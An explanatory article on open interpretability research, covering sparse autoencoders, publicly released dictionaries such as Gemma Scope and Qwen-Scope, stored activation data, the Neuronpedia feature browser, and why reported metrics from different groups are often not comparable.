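# Shared artifacts and public baselines in open interpretability research

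## What interpretability researchers share, and what makes two results comparable

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Its mechanistic branch studies the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, and much of the open work there starts from something another group released, such as a trained tool, stored data, a website, or a scoring script. Sharing lets a student with one graphics card study a model that only a company could afford to train. It also lets readers compare numbers from different groups. They tend to assume that the larger number is better, but the groups may have measured different things.

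### Activations and hook points

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is popular in this research, the list has 2,304 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

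    after attention:   h′ = h + Attention(h)
    after the MLP:     h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is a running total. Leaving normalisation aside, its value at any layer is the token's first vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added since, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token, for instance the residual stream after layer 12 at the word "bank".

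Researchers need to name the exact place in a layer where they read or edit an activation, because each layer has several and two people who both write "layer 12" may mean different vectors. TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing activations, puts a hook point at each of these places. According to its documentation page *The Hook System*, a hook point normally passes its input through unchanged, but a researcher can attach a function that reads, edits or replaces the activation. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, another page, lists three hook points per layer for the residual stream alone: on the way in, after attention, and on the way out.

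### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at an activation one number at a time rarely helps, since a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which builds on this idea, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and people also use that word for a whole SAE that has been released.

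Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, give the basic version in three equations. In slightly simpler notation:

    z = ReLU(E·x + b)
    x̂ = D·z + c
    loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds b, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). Each number in z is the value of one latent, whereas a "feature" is a concept that the model supposedly represents. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' values. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. The columns of D normally have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the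 penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D to compensate.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). E contains the same three directions, b is (−3.5, −4.5, −0.5), and c is zero. Multiplying x by E gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding b gives −0.5, −0.5 and 4.5, and ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 4.5, so one latent is active. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and with λ = 1 the loss is 4.75. Two other sets of values would have reconstructed x perfectly but with a higher loss. A value of 5 on the third latent gives a loss of 5, and values of 3 and 4 on the first two give a loss of 7. The penalty therefore favours one direction over two, as intended, but it also lowers that direction's value below the correct one, an unwanted side effect called shrinkage.

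L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers mostly study dictionaries with thousands of latents and an L0 between 20 and 200.

Most of the main variants differ in the rule for which latents stay active:

- A ReLU SAE is the basic version, with the penalty on latent values.
- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold takes over.
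- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes whatever falls below it.
- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the loss over nested slices of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation alone, and this pushes general concepts into the earliest latents.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same vector it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders with a wider, sparsely active layer to approximate MLPs.

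Researchers often test a dictionary by ablation or probing. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing what changes. Probing means training a simple classifier on activations to detect a known concept, such as whether a text is in French. In sparse probing, the classifier gets only a few latents, so it does well only if those few capture the concept.

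### Why the field relies on proxy metrics

None of this shows whether a dictionary is right. Checking would require a list of the features the language model really uses and the form each one takes inside it, and nobody has one. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but the directions that emerge are unlabeled. The activations are not enough to identify the features either, because one activation can have several exact descriptions. In the small dictionary, the vector (3, 4) is exactly 5 units of one direction, but also exactly 3 units of another plus 4 of a third. The method selects the first description because it has a lower penalty, which is no evidence that the model computes with it.

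Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat SAE output as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may be just as good. They report that two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even perfect reconstruction can explain nothing, since an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could in theory achieve it by giving each activation its own latent.

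The field uses proxy metrics, quantities that ought to improve when a dictionary improves. The traditional one is reconstruction error at a given L0. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's prediction quality remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's written description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. Other metrics use sparse probing or ablation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes how researchers justify a new design by a small difference in these scores, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. If the proxies rank dictionaries badly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like progress and overlook real improvements.

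Researchers can directly check the directions an SAE learns only on artificial data, where they know the true ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from 16,384 known directions, train SAEs on them, match each learned direction to a true one, and score the fit. They present this as a lower bound, reasoning that an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the underlying theory is unlikely to work on a real model. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because nobody knows how closely a real model resembles the artificial one.

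### Four kinds of shared object

Released dictionaries are trained SAE or transcoder weights, often in sets that cover many layers of one model. Researchers who use them don't have to train their own. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues used a billion. Loading a dictionary takes a few lines of code in SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs. SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows that the file can also record the model, the hook point and the context length (how many tokens the model saw at a time).

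Activation data consists of stored vectors that a model produced while processing a body of text. Sharing it saves other researchers from running the model, but the files are large. Activations for 500 million tokens at a single hook point in Gemma 2 2B take up about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. Karvonen and colleagues kept only a rolling buffer of 250,000 activations for their training runs. Scoring needs far less text, which makes storage worthwhile. Their sparse probing test takes about 15 minutes of one-time preparation on a consumer graphics card, then 3 minutes per dictionary.

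A feature browser is a website with a page for each latent, where researchers can look up what a latent responds to without running a model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a Neuronpedia page for a food-related latent. The page includes a passage about starch and cooking pits that strongly activates the latent, the output words the latent makes more likely ("food", "Foods", "product") and less likely, and histograms of its values.

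Benchmarks include test data, metric code and usually scores for known methods. They save researchers the work of writing tests. They also prevent many disputes about settings, because everyone who runs the code unmodified uses the same texts, context length and formula.

### What has to match

Suppose that two invented papers each propose a new SAE and report its loss recovered. Paper A reports 0.98 and paper B reports 0.96.

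| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Gemma 2 2B, base version | Gemma 2 2B, chat version |
| Hook point | residual stream leaving layer 12 | MLP output in layer 12 |
| Evaluation text | web pages, 128 tokens at a time | code and papers, 1,024 tokens at a time |
| Token handling | skips the start-of-text token | counts every token |
| Dictionary size and L0 | 65,536 latents, L0 of 100 | 16,384 latents, L0 of 40 |
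| Training | 1 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Metric formula | compares with zeroing the activation | compares with averaging the activation |
| Baseline | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |

Setup mismatches are differences in how results were produced that people overlook when they compare those results. If two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were tested in different setups, readers may not be able to tell which is better. Barez and colleagues caution that the studies behind their overview of SAE variants may use different baselines, model families, sparsity constraints and evaluation criteria.

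Even the ranking of methods can depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on one of their ablation tests in Gemma 2 2B, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Results from identical weights may not be comparable either. TransformerLens by default post-processes a model's activations when loading it, and the SAELens guide warns that this may break an SAE trained on the raw activations.

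Mistakes about the hook point are easy to miss. The model card for *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a small release for an open 7-billion-parameter model, specifies that layer L means entry L + 1 in the list of hidden states from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Anyone who reads entry L instead gets a vector from one layer too early, but sees no error message because the vector still has the right length of 4,096 numbers.

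L0 can depend on whether the start-of-text token is counted. Bussmann and colleagues found that their BatchTopK SAE used very few latents on this token, so counting it lowers L0, and the effect is larger in 128-token sequences than in 1,024-token ones. Karvonen and colleagues leave out start, end and padding tokens because some existing SAEs were not trained on them. In the SAELens guide, one code sample averages L0 over every position, and another skips the first.

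Matching the dictionaries themselves takes a lot of compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on the same data in the same order, at three sizes and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640, but the kinds that control sparsity through a penalty could still miss their targets. Bussmann and colleagues criticise an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU SAEs for using whichever SAE came closest to each target, and so comparing dictionaries of significantly different sparsity. A higher L0 generally improves reconstruction, so the less sparse dictionary in such a comparison has an advantage unrelated to its design.

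The difference in formulas could account for the whole gap. Loss recovered compares how much an SAE raises the model's prediction loss with how much wiping out the activation raises it. Barez and colleagues list three ways to wipe out the activation, which are replacing it with zeros, its average, or random noise. Suppose an SAE raises the loss by 0.2, while zeros raise it by 10 and the average raises it by 5. The same SAE then scores 0.98 by paper A's formula, which uses zeros, and 0.96 by paper B's, which uses the average.

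The choice of baseline doesn't change a method's score, but it does change how much a claimed improvement means. Barez and colleagues note that the ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty now serves mainly as a baseline, and part of any improvement over it comes from avoiding the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Paper B uses a TopK baseline, which is harder to beat.

If the weights of two dictionaries are public, anyone can rescore both with the same formula, on the same texts, leaving out the same tokens, and can add a common baseline. This removes differences in scoring, but differences in model, hook point, size or training remain unless someone trains a new dictionary.

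## Released dictionaries and activation data

The developer of a dictionary decides which model to study, where to read its activations, how many latents to train and what text to use. Anyone who downloads the dictionary inherits those decisions, and changing one usually requires retraining. Release papers and model cards record most of these decisions, though not always consistently.

### From GPT-2 small to Llama Scope

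Many early public SAEs were for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) published one for the residual stream entering each layer, choosing this model because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. Bloom trained a dictionary of about 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens in three hours. A week earlier, a dictionary twice that size had taken 20 hours to train on a billion tokens, at a computing cost of about $10.

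Within a day, a reader found a bug in the code for reviving latents that never fire. Bloom investigated and concluded that the dictionaries remained quite good. The feature browser Neuronpedia still lists them on its *GPT2-Small* page. Bloom also gave the sparsity penalty the same weight at every layer. Activations get longer in later layers, and squared error grows faster with length than the penalty does, so the penalty had relatively less influence on training there. L0 rises from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth, and some of that rise probably comes from the training recipe rather than GPT-2.

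OpenAI followed in June 2024 with TopK SAEs for the same model. Neuronpedia lists some of these with 131,072 latents and a context length of 64 tokens (*0-ATT_128K-OAI*), and Bloom's with 24,576 latents and 128 tokens (*0-RES-JB*). OpenAI's SAEs also need preprocessed input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which re-evaluated 44 released SAEs, had to subtract each vector's mean, normalise the vector and subtract the decoder bias before encoding with OpenAI's. Without these steps, the SAE still produces latent values, but not the ones OpenAI trained it to produce.

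OpenAI trained its biggest dictionary, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations. Outsiders could browse the dictionary's features but could build little on them without access to those activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) cite this problem in *Gemma Scope* as one reason for releasing a suite of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The suite covers every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind released more than 2,000 SAEs in total, counting each sparsity level separately. The project used over a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, more than most university groups would have available to repeat it.

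Gemma Scope covers some layers much more thoroughly than others. Most layers of the 2B model have dictionaries of two widths (numbers of latents), 16,384 and 65,536. The residual stream after layer 12 has dictionaries of seven widths, each double the last, up to about a million. Lieberum and colleagues wanted one place in the model where others could study feature splitting, in which one latent of a small dictionary turns into several more specialised latents in a larger one. They used layer 20 for this in the 9B model.

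In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of dictionary at two widths for each of the model's 32 layers. They hoped to reduce redundant training and give researchers a common language. They trained the dictionaries with the TopK rule, then replaced it with a threshold that keeps the same average L0.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes this as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to that date, with over a trillion trained parameters.

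*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes twelve SAEs for every layer of every model, one for each combination of three hook points (attention output, MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP), two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and two L0 targets (10 and 100). Four layers of each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of its depth, have a wider range of SAEs, with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150 and residual stream dictionaries of up to a million latents. For one combination of width and L0, these layers also have SAEs trained from different random seeds.

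Each layer also has eight transcoders, half of them with a skip connection. This is a learned matrix S that carries the MLP's input x straight to the predicted output:

    ŷ = D·z + c + S·x

An MLP's behaviour is partly linear. The skip connection's matrix handles the linear part, so the latents can represent the rest. At a given L0, transcoders with the skip connection reconstructed the MLP's output better than those without it.

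Two further types of dictionary span several layers. A model may spread one feature over several layers, and SAEs trained one layer at a time then capture it only partially. A crosscoder is trained on several layers together, which in this release are the same four layers of each model. Each of its latents reads from one of these layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones. A cross-layer transcoder uses the inputs of all the MLPs to predict all their outputs. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

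DeepMind used Matryoshka training to fix flaws found in the first suite. As expected, the earliest latents fire more often than later ones. Lieberum and colleagues had seen a cluster of latents in the first suite that fired extremely often, so McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that removed every latent active on more than 10 percent of tokens. The second suite differs from the first in its model, its loss and its sparsity rule, so if a researcher finds cleaner features in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2, the difference may come entirely from how the dictionaries were trained.

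Each dictionary also has a counterpart for the chat version of its model. DeepMind made these by further training the finished base-model dictionaries on conversations, with user messages from two public collections and replies written by Gemma. Starting from the base dictionary's weights makes it easier to compare latents before and after chat training, but it could also make the chat dictionary slow to learn features that only the chat model has.

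McDougall and colleagues report mostly traditional metrics: L0, the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation. They measured these on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They also published automated interpretability scores. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved reconstruction but had little effect on the interpretability scores. They report no test of the dictionaries against concepts chosen in advance, and they acknowledge that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of quality.

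The documents for Gemma Scope 2 contradict each other in places. The research team's post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, gives the range for the highest of three L0 labels as 90 to 150, while Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model gives 60 to 150. The card's sample code loads layer 12 from the four-layer set, but according to the technical paper that set covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The card also describes the folder as holding SAEs for the 270M base model. Layer 12 is in the 270M model's set, so someone probably adapted the card from that model's card and forgot to change the layer number and the folder description. The configuration file stored with each SAE gives its exact L0, so it is more reliable than the labels.

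### Releases for Qwen models

At first, researchers studying Alibaba's Qwen3 models had to train their own dictionaries. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) trained them for the 0.6B and 4B models, using TopK with 192 active latents and a library's default settings. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) provides SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which do not include the 0.6B or the 4B.

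A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a suite of sparse autoencoders for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The suite also covers MLP and attention outputs for the two smaller models, but it includes only the first nine layers of the 8B. The researchers trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, partly because Qwen-Scope's training text is private. In June they said they would release the weights in the coming months.

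Qwen-Scope also includes two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Their narrower dictionaries have 32K latents and an L0 of 50, and their wider ones have 128K latents and an L0 of 100. Width and sparsity change together, so users can't tell which one caused a difference between the narrower and wider dictionaries.

Smaller groups have released suites for particular purposes. The model card *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes SAEs for all 64 layers of a newer model, each trained on 110 million tokens of coding text. Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on about 70 times as many tokens, from a much wider range of text. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a paper on making models refuse harmful requests, includes only weights, without the training text or the text samples that give latents their context.

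### Choices that later users inherit

| Suite | Models | Hook points | Widths | L0 | Training text and tokens | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | residual stream | 24,576 | 12–71 | OpenWebText, 300 million | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small | include residual stream and attention output | 32K, 128K | fixed per token | OpenWebText | every vector centred and scaled; users must repeat this |
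| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, part of 27B | residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | 16K–1M | several levels per width | private, similar to Gemma 1's; 4–16 billion | one scale factor, built into the weights |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | 32K, 128K | about 50 | SlimPajama | one scale factor, built into the weights |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M–27B | residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders; multi-layer | 16K–1M | targets of 10–150 | private, similar to Gemma 3's, plus chats; token count not given | one scale factor, built into the weights |
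| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual stream | 32K–128K | 50, 100 | private | very long vectors left out |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B (chat) | residual stream; attention and MLP for the smaller two | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | FineWeb-Edu, 5–9 billion | none described |

Both Gemma suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any use with attribution, but Gemma 2 itself has separate terms from Google. A software directory lists OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* repository under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive.

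Normalisation probably causes the most trouble in practice. If the developers built a scale factor into the weights, users can feed in unscaled activations. Filtering is harder to reproduce. The Qwen Team left out activations with extreme norms, which occur mostly at the first token of a sequence, but didn't specify the cutoff, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, so anyone who rescores these SAEs has to guess which tokens to skip.

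### Activation data

An activation dataset is a large table with a row for each token and a column for each number in the activation. Users also need the tokens themselves and a record of the model, hook point and number format. The size is easy to work out:

    bytes = tokens × numbers per activation × bytes per number

An activation in Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes at a single hook point. The same tokens stored as 4-byte IDs would fit in 32 gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues report a total of about 19 petabytes (19,000 terabytes) for all hook points in the 2B and 9B models. For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes.

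DeepMind kept these files because it trained many SAEs on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. But outsiders would have to download the files first. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 115 terabytes takes more than ten days and 110 petabytes about 28 years. Streaming the files during training wouldn't help either, since a single SAE for the 9B model can use more than a gibibyte of activations per second, over eight times what that connection delivers.

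Most people therefore download the text and run the model themselves. Bloom kept a buffer of about 500,000 activations, roughly 1.5 gigabytes, and refilled it whenever training had used half of it. The sample code on the model card *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* also streams the training text and computes activations as needed.

Some releases come with smaller public data that mostly summarizes activations. Bloom shared summary pages for all 25,000 or so latents at two layers of GPT-2 small and for 5,000 at a third. Qwen3.8-27B-Scope comes with scores for each latent, such as how specific it is to code. Full activation vectors for evaluation would also be practical to share. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens. At two bytes per number, the vectors for those tokens at one hook point in Gemma 2 2B would take up less than 10 gigabytes.

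Researchers who try to repeat a measurement without a fixed copy of the data end up making a new measurement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested Gemma Scope on Wikipedia articles cut into 128-token pieces. For three SAEs that DeepMind had labelled with L0 values of 36, 70 and 107, it measured 38.3, 76.1 and 118.4, which are between 6 and 11 percent higher. Sequence length alone can change results, because Gemma Scope's reconstruction error is close to zero at the first few tokens and then rises quickly.

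Nobody outside the company can regenerate the original activations if the training text is private. With public text, researchers still have to match the order of documents, the cut-off length, the excluded tokens and the number format. Training runs that use stored activations can also differ. DeepMind's training jobs read from a shared buffer at different speeds, so they did not all see the same data in the same order.

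### How releases steer research

Researchers probably favour models and layers that already have dictionaries, but direct counts are scarce. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most of these files, doesn't track downloads for Bloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs*. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and labelled those that use or compare existing dictionaries. They mention many studies that use a dictionary from elsewhere to edit a model's behaviour or build a system, but caution that their labels don't show how common this is in the field.

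Neuronpedia's page for GPT-2 small lists five sets from February to July 2024 and two more from November 2026, when the model was seven years old. This is good indirect evidence that people still work on GPT-2 small, but it doesn't show what share of research that work accounts for.

Researchers also often use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs there for SAEBench, and Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK there. Gemma Scope's seven widths give researchers a reason to choose this layer, but someone without an existing dictionary might well choose a layer near the middle of the 26-layer model anyway.

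Teaching probably also influences which dictionaries researchers use. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, built exercises on the first Gemma Scope, and the team announced in its post that the material would move to the second. Students seem likely to start their own projects with the dictionaries they learned on, though nobody appears to have measured this.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which a result may have depended on which dictionaries were available. The CLaS-Bench benchmark compared ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A method that worked directly on the model's activations scored 84.5 at layer 20, and the equivalent method using SAE latents scored 42.3 at layer 25. Because the methods had different layers available and the benchmark picked settings for each, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be attributed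 to the SAEs alone.

The case for concentrating on a few suites is still strong, because sharing them saves a great deal of money and lets two groups examine the same latent. If one group claims that latent 5,000 responds to legal language, another can load it and look for counterexamples right away. The January study of Qwen3 and the REINS paper each relied on their own dictionaries, so a latent's number in one can't be used to find it in the other. Shared dictionaries may even be useful beyond the model they were trained on. Lieberum and colleagues ran base-model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that they raised its prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did.

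The drawback is that researchers who use only one suite can mistake its patterns for general facts about language models. In both Gemma suites, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised prediction loss more than replacing the attention output did. He, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3 1.7B, where SAEs for the attention output did worse. But DeepMind read the attention output before the layer's final matrix multiplication, while He, Wang and colleagues read it afterwards. The two groups also used different text, widths and sparsity levels, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

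DeepMind's interpretability team had already given basic research on SAEs a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2, as the team notes in the announcement post, so the size of a release is a poor measure of its developers' confidence in the method. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about tracing computations across a model and debugging strange behaviour. They still list how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem. The first suite remains available through Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation, so people working with Gemma 2 can continue to check older findings on the original weights.

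## Feature browsers and shared software

A released dictionary is a file of matrices that doesn't explain what a given latent responds to. To find out, someone has to run a large amount of text through the model and look at where the latent fires. Feature browsers save visitors this work, but show only the text, examples and labels that the site's developers chose. Software libraries also pass on their developers' choices, through default settings.

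### How a latent gets its page

Latent 20156 belongs to a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 9 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make its page, Neuronpedia ran 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each through the model and the dictionary. The prompts come from the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books, code, patents and papers. They total about 3.1 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepMind used to train even the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

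The latent was active on 0.003 percent of the tokens, or about 90, so everything the page can show about when the latent fires comes from those tokens. A browser typically sorts them by the latent's value, displays those with the highest values alongside some surrounding text, and draws a histogram of the values.

The next step doesn't need any text. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual stream with a vector for that token. Multiplying the latent's direction d with the same vector u gives a rough estimate of how much the latent raises or lowers the token's score:

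    effect on token t = d · uₜ

For latent 20156, the top result is "Dashboard" at 2.17, and the rest of the top ten are variants such as "dashboards" and "DASH". The most negative results start at only −0.36 and include "wine", "Bitter" and a code symbol, so they are probably noise. The estimate leaves out what the model's 32 later layers do with the latent's output.

Finally, a language model writes a label, and this latent has two. GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", using a method from OpenAI that lists the tokens in each example with the latent's value on each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard", using one of Neuronpedia's own methods. Only the second label suggests that the latent would fire on a sentence about a car's dashboard, which a visitor can test by typing in such a sentence.

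### From OpenAI Microscope to Neuronpedia

OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, did something similar for image models. It had a page for every neuron in the main layers of eight models, with pictures OpenAI generated to activate the neuron strongly. Researchers could link to a neuron's page from a paper so that readers could look at the neuron themselves.

Neuronpedia started in the summer of 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 small. Its founder describes the early history in Lin (2025), *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. The first data came from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, an earlier website by Neel Nanda. Lin then built a game in which players wrote labels for neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin dropped it to host SAEs for researchers.

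Lin released the site's code in March 2025, along with more than 4 terabytes of data on 11 models, including over 50 million labels. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own dictionaries, or export their data so that others can import it.

Visitors can also steer a model by adding a latent's direction to the activations as it generates text, then seeing how the text changes. Since mid-2025 they have been able to make attribution graphs, which estimate how active latents influence one another and the next token. Anthropic, whose fellows led the project, says these graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025. At the time, the site could make them only for Gemma 2 2B, with Gemma Scope's transcoders.

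As of late 2026, Neuronpedia has more than 5 terabytes of data on models from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It hosts most of the well-known public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, as well as Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench results. SAEs are no longer the main subject of its announcements. All five posts since May 2026 on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lead with something else, such as a browser for attention heads or a tool that translates activations into English.

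Other browsers arrange the same kind of information differently. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced SAEfarer, a tool for models that sort texts into categories. Its main table has a row for each latent with a histogram, a top example and an error rate. Someone who sorts by error rate starts with latents that may help explain the classifier's mistakes, whereas a Neuronpedia visitor usually starts from a topic or a latent's number.

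### Choices that every visitor inherits

The settings differ between dictionaries on the same site:

| Dictionary | Text | Prompts of 128 tokens | Labelling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAE, GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | 24,576 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini |
| Llama Scope | SlimPajama | 24,576 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B chat | the Pile | 24,576 | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
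| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B | the Pile | 16,384 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The examples on these pages come from OpenWebText for GPT-2 and from the Pile for Gemma, so anyone comparing latents between the two models is also comparing the two datasets. On Neuronpedia's page for latent 5319 of the GPT-2 dictionary, both labels are about changes or updates, but the output tokens the latent promotes most are "versions", "version" and "embodiment". "Embodiment" is a standard word in patents, and the Pile includes a collection of patent texts, while OpenWebText consists of ordinary web pages. The same latent might well have had different top examples, and a different label, if the site had used the Pile.

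Prompt length also matters. Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on 1,024-token sequences, and a latent that responds to something far back in a long document may never fire in a 128-token prompt. Using fewer prompts also leaves fewer examples of rare latents. A latent that fires once per million tokens would fire about three times in 24,576 prompts and twice in the 16,384 that Neuronpedia used for the transcoder.

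The metadata can also mislead. The page for latent 20156 lists the Pile as the SAE's dataset, but DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on private text. A researcher who copied that entry into a paper would misreport the training data.

Labelling methods disagree partly because they give the labelling model different evidence. Lin introduced a new method for attribution graphs because the older one left out output tokens and the token after each peak activation. For one latent in a Gemma Scope transcoder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote "citation numbers" with the old method and "say 8" with the new one, because the next token was always the digit 8. Lin made the new labels the default in graphs for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The new method is designed to produce very short labels and often uses lists of isolated tokens, so Lin expects it to miss subtle patterns in longer passages, but had not yet found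 an example.

According to *np_max-act-logits*, Neuronpedia's page for this method, the labelling model gets 24 tokens around each peak and the ten output tokens the latent promotes most. The label still depends on which model writes it. For latent 1 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B's first layer, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The example next to both labels is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". "Con" describes a piece of a word and "science/tech" describes the subject of the text, and one example can't show which is right. Some stored labels are plainly broken, such as an entry in Neuronpedia's list of recent labels that consists of the labelling model's working notes, including its instructions to itself.

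Wrong labels also affect search results. The site's text search compares a query with the labels, so a search for "dashboard" could miss a dashboard latent labelled "web development". A second search avoids this problem by running the visitor's text through the model and listing the latents that activate.

### Patterns that fail on other text

The classic warning about top examples is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. Among Quora questions, neuron 221's top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.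 Someone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing meaning for the neuron.

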